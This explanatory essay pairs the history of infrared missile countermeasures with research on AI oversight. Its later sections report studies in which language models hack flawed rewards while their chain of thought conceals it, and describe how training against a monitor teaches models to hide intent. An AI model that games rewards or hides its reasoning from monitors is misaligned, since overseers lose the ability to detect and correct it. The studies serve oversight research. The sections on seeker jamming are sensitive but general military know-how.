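The jammer exploits the seeker's timing. A spin-scan seeker gets one burst of flicker from the aircraft per turn of the reticle, and the jammer sends its own rapid pulses while the plain half of the reticle covers the aircraft's image. The detector then receives a second burst, half a turn out of step, as it would from a target on the opposite side of the axis. If the aircraft delivers irradiance $S$, the jammer delivers $J$, and the plain half of the reticle lets through a fraction $\tau$ of the radiation, the net steering signal is roughly proportional to

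$$S-\tau J.$$

In early seekers $\tau$ was usually about one half, so the jammer had to be twice as bright as the aircraft to cancel its signal, and even brighter to push the seeker away.

The jammer cannot measure how fast the reticle rotates, so it sweeps through the range of rates that engineers expect. The false target then circles the real one, and the seeker's aim point spirals outward until the aircraft leaves the seeker's view. For part of each cycle, however, the pulses are in phase with the aircraft's own signal and strengthen it. Ignoring absorption by the air, a signal four times as strong lets the missile detect the aircraft from twice as far away. White warns that a weak jammer may therefore be worse than no jammer.

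### Why conical scan weakened thermal jammers

In a conical-scan seeker, a tilted or offset mirror makes the field of view circle around the seeker's axis. An aircraft on the axis stays near the edge of the view, and its image crosses the reticle's spokes at a steady rate. If the aircraft drifts slightly to one side, the rate rises and falls once per circle, and the timing of that change shows the direction of the drift. If it drifts further, it drops out of view for part of each circle.

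Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the axis. To push the seeker further away, the jammer has to create a false target on the left, so its pulses must arrive while the seeker's view is on the left of the circle. But the jammer is on the aircraft, which is out of view then. A flare doesn't have this problem, because it is a real source in a different place.

A very strong source outside the field of view can still scatter some light into the detector. Jamming can also cause some misses by disturbing the missile's flight, as engineers hoped after the Redeye trial. Designers also moved to longer wavelengths, which made jamming even harder. A thermal jammer spreads its power over a wide area, and White concludes that it could not reach the intensity these seekers required.

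### What an image exposes

Seekers next adopted the staring array, a grid of detectors that records the whole scene at once, as a digital camera does. *Modeling countermeasures to imaging infrared seekers* (Cox, Batten and colleagues, 2004) is an early public study of what this change meant for aircraft. It attributes the rapid spread of imaging seekers partly to civilian demand for infrared cameras and to processors fast enough to analyse the pictures.

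In an image, a single flare looks nothing like an aircraft for much of the missile's approach, because the aircraft has an extended shape and the flare is a point. Suppose each pixel covers half a milliradian, or half a metre at a range of 1 km. A 15-metre aircraft seen from the side spans 6 pixels at 5 km and 30 pixels at 1 km. A flame 30 cm wide fits inside one pixel until the missile is within 600 metres. The difference is smaller from directly behind the aircraft, and it disappears at very long range, where the aircraft is also a point.

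How well an imaging seeker resists flares depends on what its processor does with the picture. Suppose a flare covers 2 pixels next to an aircraft that covers 30, each flare pixel is 50 times as bright as an aircraft pixel, and the software treats the whole patch as one object. If the software aims at the patch's average position weighted by brightness, the aim point moves 77 percent of the way from the aircraft to the flare, much as it would in a spin-scan seeker. If it weights every pixel equally, the aim point moves only 6 percent of the way.

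Yurttaş (2013), in *A Surface-to-Air Missile Equipped with a Tracking Based ECCM Techniques*, simulated a two-band infrared imaging seeker against an F-16 that released ordinary and spectral flares. The processor removed the background, grouped the remaining pixels into objects and measured each object's area, position and ratio between the bands. It then weighted tests of area, colour and motion to decide which object was the aircraft. A flare with the right colour could therefore still fail on area or motion. None of the earlier simulations combined colour and motion tests.

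Flares could still work against imaging seekers, however. Cox and colleagues at a British defence laboratory measured how flares looked in several infrared bands and modelled their effect on a missile's flight. Their first studies found that existing countermeasures could be very effective because they defeated the seeker's image-processing software. The team had no enemy seekers to examine and planned trials against stand-ins, so the result depends on how closely the modelled software resembled the software in enemy seekers. Image processing has also improved greatly since 2004.

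White describes a missile's target tracker as the "window" through which false information can enter its guidance. Conical scan kept a jammer's signal out for part of each circle, and imaging kept out many small, bright decoys. But software had to interpret the image, and that software became a new route for false information. A cloud of burning foil, for example, can fill many pixels, so it would pass a test of area alone, though a test of shape might reject it because it lacks an aircraft's outline.

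### A narrow beam and its price

Laser jammers restored the advantage that thermal jammers had lost. If a jammer emits power $P$ in the seeker's band and spreads it over a solid angle $\Omega$, and the aircraft's own intensity is $I$, the ratio of jamming to aircraft signal at the missile is

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P}{\Omega I}.$$

The ratio doesn't depend on range, because both signals weaken with distance in the same way. The designer can therefore raise it only by increasing the power or narrowing the beam.

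A thermal jammer that covers every direction around the aircraft and 30 degrees from top to bottom spreads its power over about 3.3 steradians. A beam a tenth of a degree wide covers about 2.4 millionths of a steradian, so the same power produces a signal more than a million times as strong. Lasers emit much less power in the relevant bands, but a laser with a thousandth of the thermal jammer's power would still produce a signal more than a thousand times as strong. At that strength, light scattered inside a conical-scan seeker can drive it off the target.

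The beam in this example is only 3.5 metres wide at 2 km, and it misses the missile if the aim is off by more than a twentieth of a degree. White reports that laser jammers worked well in laboratory tests in the mid-1970s, but the aircraft also needed a sensor that reliably detected the missile and a turret that could follow it. Laser jamming therefore brought back the need for missile warning, which thermal jammers had avoided.

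A warning sensor has to pick out a small rocket flame from sunlight, fires and city lights. One useful sign is that a missile on a collision course stays at a nearly constant bearing, while the background moves. Another is how quickly the source brightens. If a flame of constant intensity approaches at speed $v$ from range $R$, its irradiance $E$ is proportional to $1/R^2$, so the time to impact is

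$$\frac{R}{v}=\frac{2E}{dE/dt}.$$

If the irradiance is rising at 50 percent a second, the missile is about four seconds away. This estimate requires neither the range nor the speed. White considers no single sign reliable enough and recommends combining several to keep false alarms low. Time is short, since shoulder-fired missiles in Iraq were sometimes launched from within 1 to 2 km, and a missile that averages 500 m/s covers 1.5 km in three seconds.

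### Homing on the jammer

A laser jammer's beam reveals where the jammer is. White expected missile designers to respond by protecting seekers against laser pulses and by adding home-on-jam, in which the missile steers towards the source of the jamming. A flare draws the missile away from the aircraft, but a laser jammer is on board. If the jammer fails to break the seeker's lock and the seeker can home on its beam, it makes the aircraft easier to follow.

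White also suggested that jammers might use laser light reflected from the missile's optics. The reflection could show, for example, how the seeker scans, and the jammer could adjust its pulses to match. In 2012, White knew of no operational way to get feedback from a heat-seeking missile. A jammer with this kind of feedback would be more like an AI model in training, which receives a score for each attempt. Missile designers would probably respond by making the optics reflect less light.

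These forecasts do not show that any particular missile can home on a laser. White thought laser jammers might be effective against imaging seekers, especially as lasers became more powerful, but that crews might have to combine them with decoys. White describes the ultimate goal as a laser strong enough to damage the seeker's sensor. An imaging array has no rotating reticle whose timing a jammer could imitate, so the laser would have to overload or damage the array, or confuse the software that processes its images.

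### Warning and laser systems in 2026

Helicopters now carry laser jammers in large numbers. In September 2026 the US Army awarded Northrop Grumman $4.8 billion for its Common Infrared Countermeasures system, CIRCM (Nieberg, 2026, *Army pays nearly $5 billion for massive defensive upgrade to helicopter fleet*). A missile warning system alerts CIRCM, which tracks the missile and jams its seeker with a laser. The Army plans to fit CIRCM to all its helicopters.

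The Army told Nieberg that it could not reveal how many systems were in the field. But according to Militarnyi's *Entire U.S. Army Helicopter Fleet to Be Equipped with CIRCM Laser Systems* (2026), the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, says it has delivered more than 700 and that over 550 helicopters carry one. Militarnyi puts the automatic response time at under half a second and notes that a laser, unlike a flare dispenser, does not run out. Neither article gives a success rate against missiles.

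The US Marine Corps is buying DAIRCM, a system that combines missile warning, laser warning, detection of hostile gunfire and a directed jammer (D'Urso, 2026, *Leonardo DRS to Produce DAIRCM Defensive System*). The program began with an urgent request in 2015, but DAIRCM entered low-rate production only in November 2026, even though the Navy had put it on a fast track.

Fighters are further behind. The F-15EX, a new American fighter, entered service with mountings for a missile warning system but no system. *U.S. Air Force Looks To Finally Add Missile Warning System To F-15EX* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force asked industry for one on 29 September 2026 but has not committed to buying it. Missile warning is also harder for fighters, because a missile fired from another aircraft may burn out its motor miles away, leaving only its warm body to detect. Some warning sensors look for ultraviolet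 light from the rocket flame, but a fighter's own afterburner emits it too.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

An AI agent's actions often look the same whether its intentions are good or bad. For example, an agent that edits a test file may be correcting a faulty test or making a broken program pass. Its written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, may show which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that misbehaving models often state their plans openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

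Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than one that saw only its actions. But when training penalised flagged reasoning, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites four further studies in which training pressure made reasoning less useful to a monitor.

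A more recent comparison also favours reading the reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) covers models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. Monitors given only the actions did much worse than monitors given the reasoning. In several examples, a cue that the researchers had put in the prompt influenced the answer. The reasoning connected the cue to the answer, but the short final answer left the connection out.

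Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans. The first is necessity. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. For a long calculation, it has to use the text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The second is habit, since a model may explain itself even when it doesn't need to.

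Monitors that read a model's reasoning are much better protected when the model needs to write that reasoning down than when it does so only out of habit, which is easy to change. A model that needs to write down a plan cannot easily hide it without becoming less able to carry it out, just as an aircraft cannot easily hide its engine's heat without giving up thrust. Even then, only some of the reasoning is sure to appear in the text, and the model could in principle write it in a form that people cannot understand. Monitors can also read a model's activations, the internal numbers behind each word, which may contain evidence missing from the text.

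### How informative the reasoning remains

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow a model's chain of thought, and treating a decline in legibility as an early warning that monitoring is becoming harder. The measure does not cover models that try to deceive the reader, and clear text can still misrepresent what the model will do.

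Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure in *Monitorability Is Trainable* to study shorter reasoning, which developers want because it costs less. An AI judge rated from 0 to 4 how legible the reasoning was and how much of the necessary reasoning it included. Training the open model GPT-OSS-120B to write less caused a modest drop in its average score on a set of science questions, from 3.79 to 3.48, even though nobody had trained it to hide anything.

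Yan and Hewitt found a much larger problem when the reward itself was wrong. They trained three open models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions:

- In the writing task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- In the judging task, the model had to score two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini.
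- In the coding task, the reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed others.

The trained models followed the flawed reward 87 percent of the time on average. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of those cases, even though the models had been trained without a monitor. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the length limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. Some coding models reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code".

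Replacing the monitor with a much stronger model helped only where the reasoning contained a clue, such as a long list of topics to cover or a draft of the faulty program. It didn't help on the judging task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned which company's model had written each answer.

The 18 percent figure has two limits. The monitor received the prompt and the reasoning but not the final answer, where a simple word count would have caught every violation in the writing task. The hacks, such as writing too much or preferring Gemini, also required little thought, so the models had no need to write down what they were doing. Korbak and colleagues are most hopeful about monitoring reasoning for harmful acts that require long planning, which these tasks do not test. They also caution that not every dangerous act will need such planning.

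### When the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses $p$ points when a monitor flags its reasoning. It can try to solve the problem, cheat and write about it in its reasoning, or cheat without mentioning it. The invented figures below show the average reward for each option.

| Behaviour | Passes the tests | Flagged | Reward if $p=1$ | Reward if $p=20$ |
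|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 30% | 3% | 0.27 | −0.30 |
| Open cheating | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | −17.00 |
| Silent cheating | 100% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Either penalty makes open cheating unattractive, but silent cheating still scores higher than honest work. The penalty would have to exceed 35 points for honest work to score higher, because honest attempts sometimes trigger false alarms too. If the monitor flagged silent cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty would be large enough.

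Anwar and colleagues produced a model in roughly this position. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible tests without being flagged by a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. Because the monitor flagged only 1.4 percent of this version's hacks but 2.9 percent of its other solutions, a larger penalty for flags would have encouraged hacking. The researchers chose this version for how much it concealed, so the result is not an estimate of what ordinary training does.

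The comparison with missiles fails here because measuring an aircraft with a new sensor does not change the aircraft. Aircraft designers do respond to better seekers, as they did by lowering the F-22's infrared emissions, but that takes years and a new design. When a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, every training step can change the model being monitored, and the model's reasoning, which made the monitor useful, may change first.

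Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward removes the most direct pressure on a model's reasoning, but indirect pressure remains. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its answers, so rewarding answers that look harmless may also make the reasoning look harmless. Developers who use a monitor only to find and repair faulty training tasks may still, over several training runs, end up favouring models whose reasoning the monitor does not flag.

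### Training a model to be easier to monitor

An AI developer controls both the monitor and the model, whereas a missile designer cannot make an enemy aircraft give off more heat. Yan and Hewitt used this control to make hacks more visible. After a first training run, they had another model compare high-reward and low-reward outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model. They put the description in the prompt for half its attempts, but taught it to respond as if the description were absent.

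The models learned to mention the flawed reward in their reasoning. The monitor then caught 85 percent of hacks, up from 18 percent, but the models still hacked 79 percent of the time. The method also caused false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, particularly in the judging task.

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair their concealing model without showing it any monitor's verdict. For each prompt, the model wrote $n$ pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after reasoning $k$, and let $\bar p_i$ be the average of that probability over all $n$ pieces of reasoning. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, output $i$ and its own reasoning earned the score

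$$\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}.$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three alternatives. The average is 0.275 and the score is about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four, the score is zero, because the reasoning gives no information about which output will follow. The training focused on the least informative reasoning.

A model could raise this score by inventing a private code, such as a harmless phrase it used whenever it was about to cheat. So the researchers limited how much training could change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. This limit made a large difference to false alarms.

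| Model | Hacks flagged | Other solutions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Repaired without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 |
| Repaired with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |

The version without the limit exposed more hacks, but its flags were much less informative. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded a model only for writing more, its reasoning grew to almost the same length, but only 3.9 percent of its hacks were flagged.

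Even with the better repair, the monitor missed 63 percent of the hacks. The test used a small model whose hacks the researchers could check with hidden tests. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model has lost the ability to hide its reasoning when it matters.

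## Reprogramming, variety and the speed of adaptation

Opponents eventually learn how a seeker works by capturing a missile or watching it in use. Designers have three main ways to keep the seeker useful after that. They can change its software, field many different designs at once, or hold back some of its abilities until a war. AI developers can do something similar with reward models and monitors, but a model in training adapts much faster than an air force.

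### New software for an old missile

In early seekers, the rules for rejecting flares were built into the circuits, so adding a rule required a new missile. The US Army's Stinger-RMP (Reprogrammable Microprocessor) could in principle be adapted to a new flare by loading new software into missiles the Army already owned.

In practice, the Stinger missile needed new hardware as well as new software. According to DOT&E's *Stinger Missile Upgrades*, a report for the 1997 financial year, tests in the late 1980s revealed operational deficiencies in the missile. The first upgrade, Block I, included new software, a new roll sensor, a new battery, a better processor and more memory. The second, Block II, was to add an imaging array. Software can only reinterpret what a detector measures, so it could not have made the old detector produce an image.

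The upgrades also took a long time. The Secretary of Defense ordered the Army to fix the deficiencies and then run an operational test under simulated combat conditions. A plan for 24 test firings was approved in 1991, but the Army suspended testing during the Gulf War and rushed the missile into the field. By 1997 the Army planned to field more than 10,000 Block I missiles, and DOT&E noted that none had been operationally tested. So there is no good public evidence that reprogramming restored the Stinger's performance. The whole programme cost about $7.3 billion, but that total doesn't list the software separately.

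A software fix has no effect until it is installed on the weapon. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report, describes a timing error that grew the longer a Patriot air-defence battery ran. The Army learned of the error from Israeli data on 11 February 1991, and programmers released a correction on 16 February. The correction reached the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, one day after that battery failed to track a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A new flare-rejection rule would also have to be delivered to weapons in the field, although the Patriot error was an ordinary bug unrelated to decoys.

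The equipment for loading software ages too. DOT&E warned that obsolete smart cards and the obsolete software that writes to them would probably make it harder to reprogram the US Navy's version of LAIRCM, a laser jammer for large aircraft.

AI developers avoid most of these delays. A reward model runs on the developer's own computers, and replacing it takes minutes once a better one exists, but finding out what the old one gets wrong takes longer.

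### Many types of missile at once

White thinks the main challenge for decoy designers is the number of different missiles in service, including new designs that nobody on their side has examined.

Kopp (2009), in *PLA Air to Air Missiles*, describes how Russia makes the R-27 missile harder to defend against by selling it with a choice of seekers. One follows the echoes of the launching aircraft's radar, another follows heat, and a third homes on the target's own radar. A pilot who knows that an R-27 is coming may still not know whether to release chaff, release flares or switch off the radar. Switching off the radar also means the pilot can no longer use it to find the enemy. Kopp was arguing for more Australian spending on defences and gives no figures for aircraft lost, so this is evidence only of the burden on the defender.

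The American Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974) gives a more direct measurement, comparing the brightness of a standard flare with that of a B-52 bomber. The flare was about ten times as bright as the bomber in the band used by the Soviet ATOLL missile, but only about four times as bright in the longer-wavelength band used by the American Falcon. A poorly burning flare therefore had much less margin against the Falcon, and the only failure in the valid tests occurred when a Falcon did not respond to a dim flare.

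Missiles with different names often have related designs. The Soviet Union copied the Sidewinder, China copied the Soviet version as the PL-2, and the PL-5 evolved from the PL-2. Other Chinese missiles came from French and Israeli designs. A countermeasure that exploits a feature shared by related missiles may work against all of them. Similarly, a panel of AI judges with correlated errors provides fewer independent judgments than it has members.

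Variety also costs money and makes it harder to know how well each design works. Each one needs its own spares, training and tests. Suppose an air force can afford 60 live shots. If it uses them all to test one missile design and every shot hits, it can be 95 percent confident that the true hit rate in those conditions is above 95 percent. If it divides them equally among six designs and every shot hits, it can be 95 percent confident only that a given design's hit rate is above 74 percent.

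### Modes held back until war

The US military keeps some features of its equipment unused in peacetime and calls them "wartime reserve modes". A radar, for example, might have frequencies that its crews never transmit on during exercises, so that nobody can record them. A heat seeker transmits nothing, so its equivalent would be a rejection test that stays switched off in training shots.

Good public evidence is scarce, partly because a mode that worked may still be secret. The best-documented case is chaff. The RAF held it back for more than a year, and it protected bombers best on the first night it was used.

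A new weapon can have the same effect. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria used the Soviet SA-6 missile in combat for the first time, and Israeli aircraft had no effective jammer for its guidance radar. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks. That total cannot measure the value of surprise, because guns and older missiles caused many of the losses and the SA-6 was a complete new system rather than a hidden mode.

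Holding a mode back means crews get little practice with it and testers see it in fewer conditions. The secret may also leak before anyone uses it. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent a year, a mode has a 35 percent chance of still being secret after ten years.

### What a captured missile teaches

Taiwanese pilots first fired the Sidewinder in combat in 1958. By the usual account, one missile lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union was producing a direct copy, which it exported widely. According to White, this spurred American flare development in the late 1960s, because American pilots now had to expect attacks with copies of their own missile.

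The copying also helped the United States. Toothman and Loughmiller could simulate the ATOLL well because it was so close to the Sidewinder. But the US Air Force later obtained real ATOLLs, and the Foreign Technology Division found an important difference that engineers would have missed if they had only the Sidewinder. In tests in 1969, an infrared countermeasure called QRC-399 had to produce more than twice the aircraft's own signal to deceive either missile reliably, but it drew the ATOLL away faster because the ATOLL's seeker could turn more quickly.

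In the flare tests of 1970 and 1971, an F-4C fighter carrying an ATOLL seeker and a Falcon seeker flew one or five miles behind a B-52. The bomber released one, two or three flares, then turned and climbed while the fighter's rear crew member watched what each seeker did. The flares drew the ATOLL seeker away from the bomber in every valid test.

The conditions favoured the flares. The bomber's exhaust was unusually cool, and at five miles the ATOLL had trouble detecting the aircraft. The fighter often had to close to within four miles before the seeker would lock on. The flares' perfect score with such a dim target is little evidence that they would protect a fighter using its afterburner.

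Still, having real ATOLLs let the Americans try one countermeasure after another against them.

Two recoveries reported in April 2026 may have given other countries the same opportunity. During the rescue of an American airman in Iran, two C-130 transport aircraft got stuck at an improvised airfield, and US forces destroyed them to keep them out of Iranian hands (Fortune, 2026). Wu and Zhang (2026) write in *机载定向红外对抗系统*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, that an Iranian video from that month shows a nearly intact LAIRCM laser turret that Iranians had taken from the wreck of an MC-130J.

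The aircraft's destruction is well established, but the turret's recovery is not. Defence Security Asia's *Iran Claims It Captured Secret U.S. LAIRCM Turret in Isfahan* notes that independent analysts had not verified what the object was and that the United States had not confirmed losing any intact secret equipment. In August, Iran displayed wreckage from the war. The Aviationist (2026) could not pick out the C-130 remains in the pictures, although they were reportedly there, and observed that wreckage almost always gives an opponent some intelligence.

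If the turret is genuine, the wavelengths its laser can produce are a more important secret than the pattern of its pulses. The United States can change the pattern with new software, but changing the wavelengths would be much harder because it could mean new hardware on every aircraft.

The other recovered item, shown in a video from Syria, appears to be the infrared seeker of a THAAD interceptor, an American missile that destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them. Trevithick (2026), in *THAAD Kill Vehicle's Infrared Seeker Appears To Have Been Found In Syria*, explains that access to the seeker would show an opponent its performance limits and help them develop countermeasures. He adds that Iran, Russia and China were already learning from watching THAAD in use. Nobody has established who has the seeker now.

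### How long an answer takes

The delays below come from the cases with usable dates.

| New weapon or countermeasure | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff over Hamburg, July 1943 | Demonstration of the Würzlaus radar fix | 16 days |
| Chaff over Hamburg, July 1943 | First fixes on 60 percent of Würzburg radars | About 3 months |
| Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, early 1960s | US flight tests against real copies, 1969–71 | 6 to 11 years |
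| Styx missiles sink the *Eilat*, October 1967 | Israeli boats use chaff and jammers in battle, October 1973 | At most 6 years |
| Stinger in Afghanistan, September 1986 | Soviet aircraft fly higher or at night | Probably weeks to months |
| Stinger in Afghanistan, September 1986 | Better flares and more dispensers | No reliable public date |

These dates mark different stages, from a first demonstration to use in battle, so the delays are only roughly comparable. For example, the Israeli navy may have been ready well before it demonstrated this in war.

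The war in Afghanistan shows why measuring adaptation by a single delay can mislead. The United States first helped the Afghan resistance obtain Soviet SA-7b missiles. These put no American secrets at risk, but flares easily defeated them. It then supplied Stingers, which by the usual account shot down their first helicopters on 25 September 1986. The quickest Soviet response was to fly at night or at high altitude. This saved aircraft, but White reports that it ruined their bombing accuracy, so they could no longer do much of their job. The Soviet Union also sped up flare development and fitted more dispensers. Its troops captured their first Stingers in January 1987, a little over three months after the first losses.

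Historians disagree about the Stinger's effect on the war. White argues that the loss of close air support contributed to the Soviet withdrawal. Kuperman (1999), in *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, argues that Soviet leaders had already decided to leave and that countermeasures soon made the missile less effective. Either way, using the best available seeker exposed it to capture, and Stingers later turned up in other countries.

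### One attempt or half a million

An aircrew releases flares without knowing which type of missile is coming. A jammer works "open loop", in White's phrase, because it gets no signal back from the seeker. Crews who survive know that the missile missed but often not why, and crews who die cannot report which decoy failed. By contrast, a training run of 500 steps with 1,000 scored answers per step gives the optimizer half a million scores.

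This difference changes how useful variety is. Suppose an enemy has five types of missile in equal numbers, and an aircraft carries a flare that defeats only one of them. The flare works in one attack out of five, so a crew relying on flares alone has about a 0.03 percent chance of surviving five attacks.

Suppose an exploit makes one of five reward models score an answer five points too high, while the other four score it correctly. The ensemble's average is then one point too high. The four correct scores don't destroy the model being trained, as a missile that ignores flares can destroy an aircraft. If the extra point makes the exploit score higher than honest answers, training will reinforce it.

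Picking one of the $J$ reward models at random for each answer looks more like the missile case, but it doesn't help much. The expected score of an answer $y$ is still the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r_j(y).$$

Over thousands of attempts, the model learns from that average. Random choice protects against an opponent who has to survive every encounter, but it mostly adds noise for one who can fail with little consequence and try again. An ensemble still limits the reward for fooling a single member, but it does so by averaging errors rather than by keeping the model uncertain about which member is judging.

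A monitor whose verdicts never reach training is closer to a missile seeker. MacDermott (2025) makes a related argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose 20 percent of training runs produce a model that misbehaves, and a monitor catches 80 percent of those models and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones. Of every 100 models, 4 bad ones and 76 good ones pass, so 5 percent of those that pass are bad. If the developer starts a new, independent run after each rejection, that figure stays at 5 percent however many attempts it takes.

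The figure rises if the developer uses the verdicts to adjust the training. If the adjustments teach models to hide misbehaviour, so that the monitor catches only 20 percent of the bad ones, 16 bad models pass alongside the 76 good ones. Then 17 percent of the models that pass are bad, though the monitor's approval looks the same in both cases.

Feedback can also reach a model after training. An agent that sees an error message whenever a monitor blocks an action can try a different action within the same task. The developer can limit this feedback, bringing the monitor closer to the missile case, by delaying the response or sending the flag only to a human reviewer, but then some harmful actions will go ahead before anyone stops them.

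### Updating the reward model during training

If an optimizer keeps finding new exploits, the developer can keep correcting the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed why this matters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained game-playing agents with a reward model based on people's choices between short video clips, and normally collected new choices as the agent changed. When they trained the reward model only on early clips, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies.

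Chatbot developers adopted the same approach. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and chatbots about once a week with new human comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did much the same for Meta's *Llama 2*, collecting more than a million comparisons over successive versions of the model. They warned that a reward model quickly becomes less accurate if it isn't trained on the newest version's answers.

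Training only on new data can also make a model lose earlier skills. At one stage, Touvron and colleagues trained a new version of Llama 2 only on the previous version's best answers, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by adding good answers from earlier versions to the training data. Similarly, a seeker tuned to reject only the latest flares could be fooled by older ones that an enemy still had.

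Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated updating more systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected preferences on the current model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. They varied which data they carried forward, which reward models they used and where each round of training started.

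Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round also brought a smaller gain. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, although it gave up some of the progress from earlier rounds. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model, so correcting the evaluator may not correct a model that has already learned to exploit it.

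Human judges may share some of the reward model's weaknesses, such as a preference for confident answers, and more rounds of their judgements would not fix these weaknesses.

Ordinary updating is also delayed because people cannot label an exploit until it appears in the answers they read. Suppose an exploit begins at one answer in a million, and each training step raises its odds by 5 percent. If people read 1,000 answers at each update, the exploit must reach 0.3 percent of answers before they have a 95 percent chance of seeing it in a given update, which takes about 164 steps. After another 119 steps, it makes up half of all answers. The developer has to notice it, label it and retrain the reward model within those 119 steps.

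The legal reasoning model lost six points of accuracy between steps 15 and 30 of its run, so updates every 100 steps would have come too late to prevent the loss.

Bukharin and colleagues (2025) shortened the delay by looking for exploits on purpose. Their adversarial model found poor answers that the reward model scored highly, and they added these to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. Chatbots trained with the improved reward models were more stable and did better, both in simulated experiments and with real preference data.

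Developers can also choose which answers people label next. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing answers that an ensemble disagreed on worked no better than choosing at random.

A reward model can change continuously when there is a reliable way to check answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model while training a model on maths problems. A rule-based checker picked out clearly correct answers, and another model turned them into wrong ones for comparison. With a small Qwen model, average accuracy ended a tiny 0.54 percentage points higher than with the rule-based reward alone. More usefully, updating the reward model prevented the collapse that occurred when it stayed fixed. But the method depends on a checker that is right when it accepts an answer, and open-ended tasks such as giving advice rarely have one.

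In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to avoid new labels by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current model was likely to write. This improved results in their experiments, but reweighting cannot teach the reward model about an exploit that appears nowhere in the old data.

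### How a held-out evaluator wears out

The closest equivalent of a mode held back until war is a held-out evaluator, which the developer keeps out of the training reward and uses only to check the result. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a chatbot against one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the held-out model scoring the chatbot lower. The check therefore revealed overoptimization that the training score did not show, though probably not all of it, since both models learned from the same kind of data.

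Developers will want to act on such a check, but each time they do, it becomes less independent. Suppose a training run saves $N$ checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training), and the developer keeps the one that the held-out evaluator scores highest. This is best-of-$N$ selection among models instead of answers, and the search bound for ensembles applies here too.

Let the checkpoints' true qualities have standard deviation $s$ and the evaluator's errors have standard deviation $v$. If both are normally distributed and independent, the chosen checkpoint's expected gain in true quality over an average checkpoint, and the expected overstatement in its score, are

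$$\text{gain}=m_N\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+v^2}},\qquad \text{overstatement}=m_N\frac{v^2}{\sqrt{s^2+v^2}},$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values, about 1.54 for 10 checkpoints and 2.51 for 100.

| Checkpoints compared | $s$ | $v$ | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 very different ones | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 similar ones | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 similar ones | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

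Selection is worthwhile when the checkpoints differ in quality. Among 100 similar checkpoints, the winner scores more than five points above average, but nearly all of that lead is error. Real checkpoints from one run share many of their errors, so 100 of them behave like fewer independent ones. But their errors may not average to zero, because training against a related reward model can push all the later checkpoints towards answers that the held-out evaluator also overrates.

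The evaluator has to be good at the specific choice the developer uses it for. Afrin and Shihab describe work by Landesberg (2026) on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. A judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its ability to pick the best answer to a given prompt, because much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. A held-out evaluator could likewise look accurate overall but be poor at telling two similar checkpoints apart.

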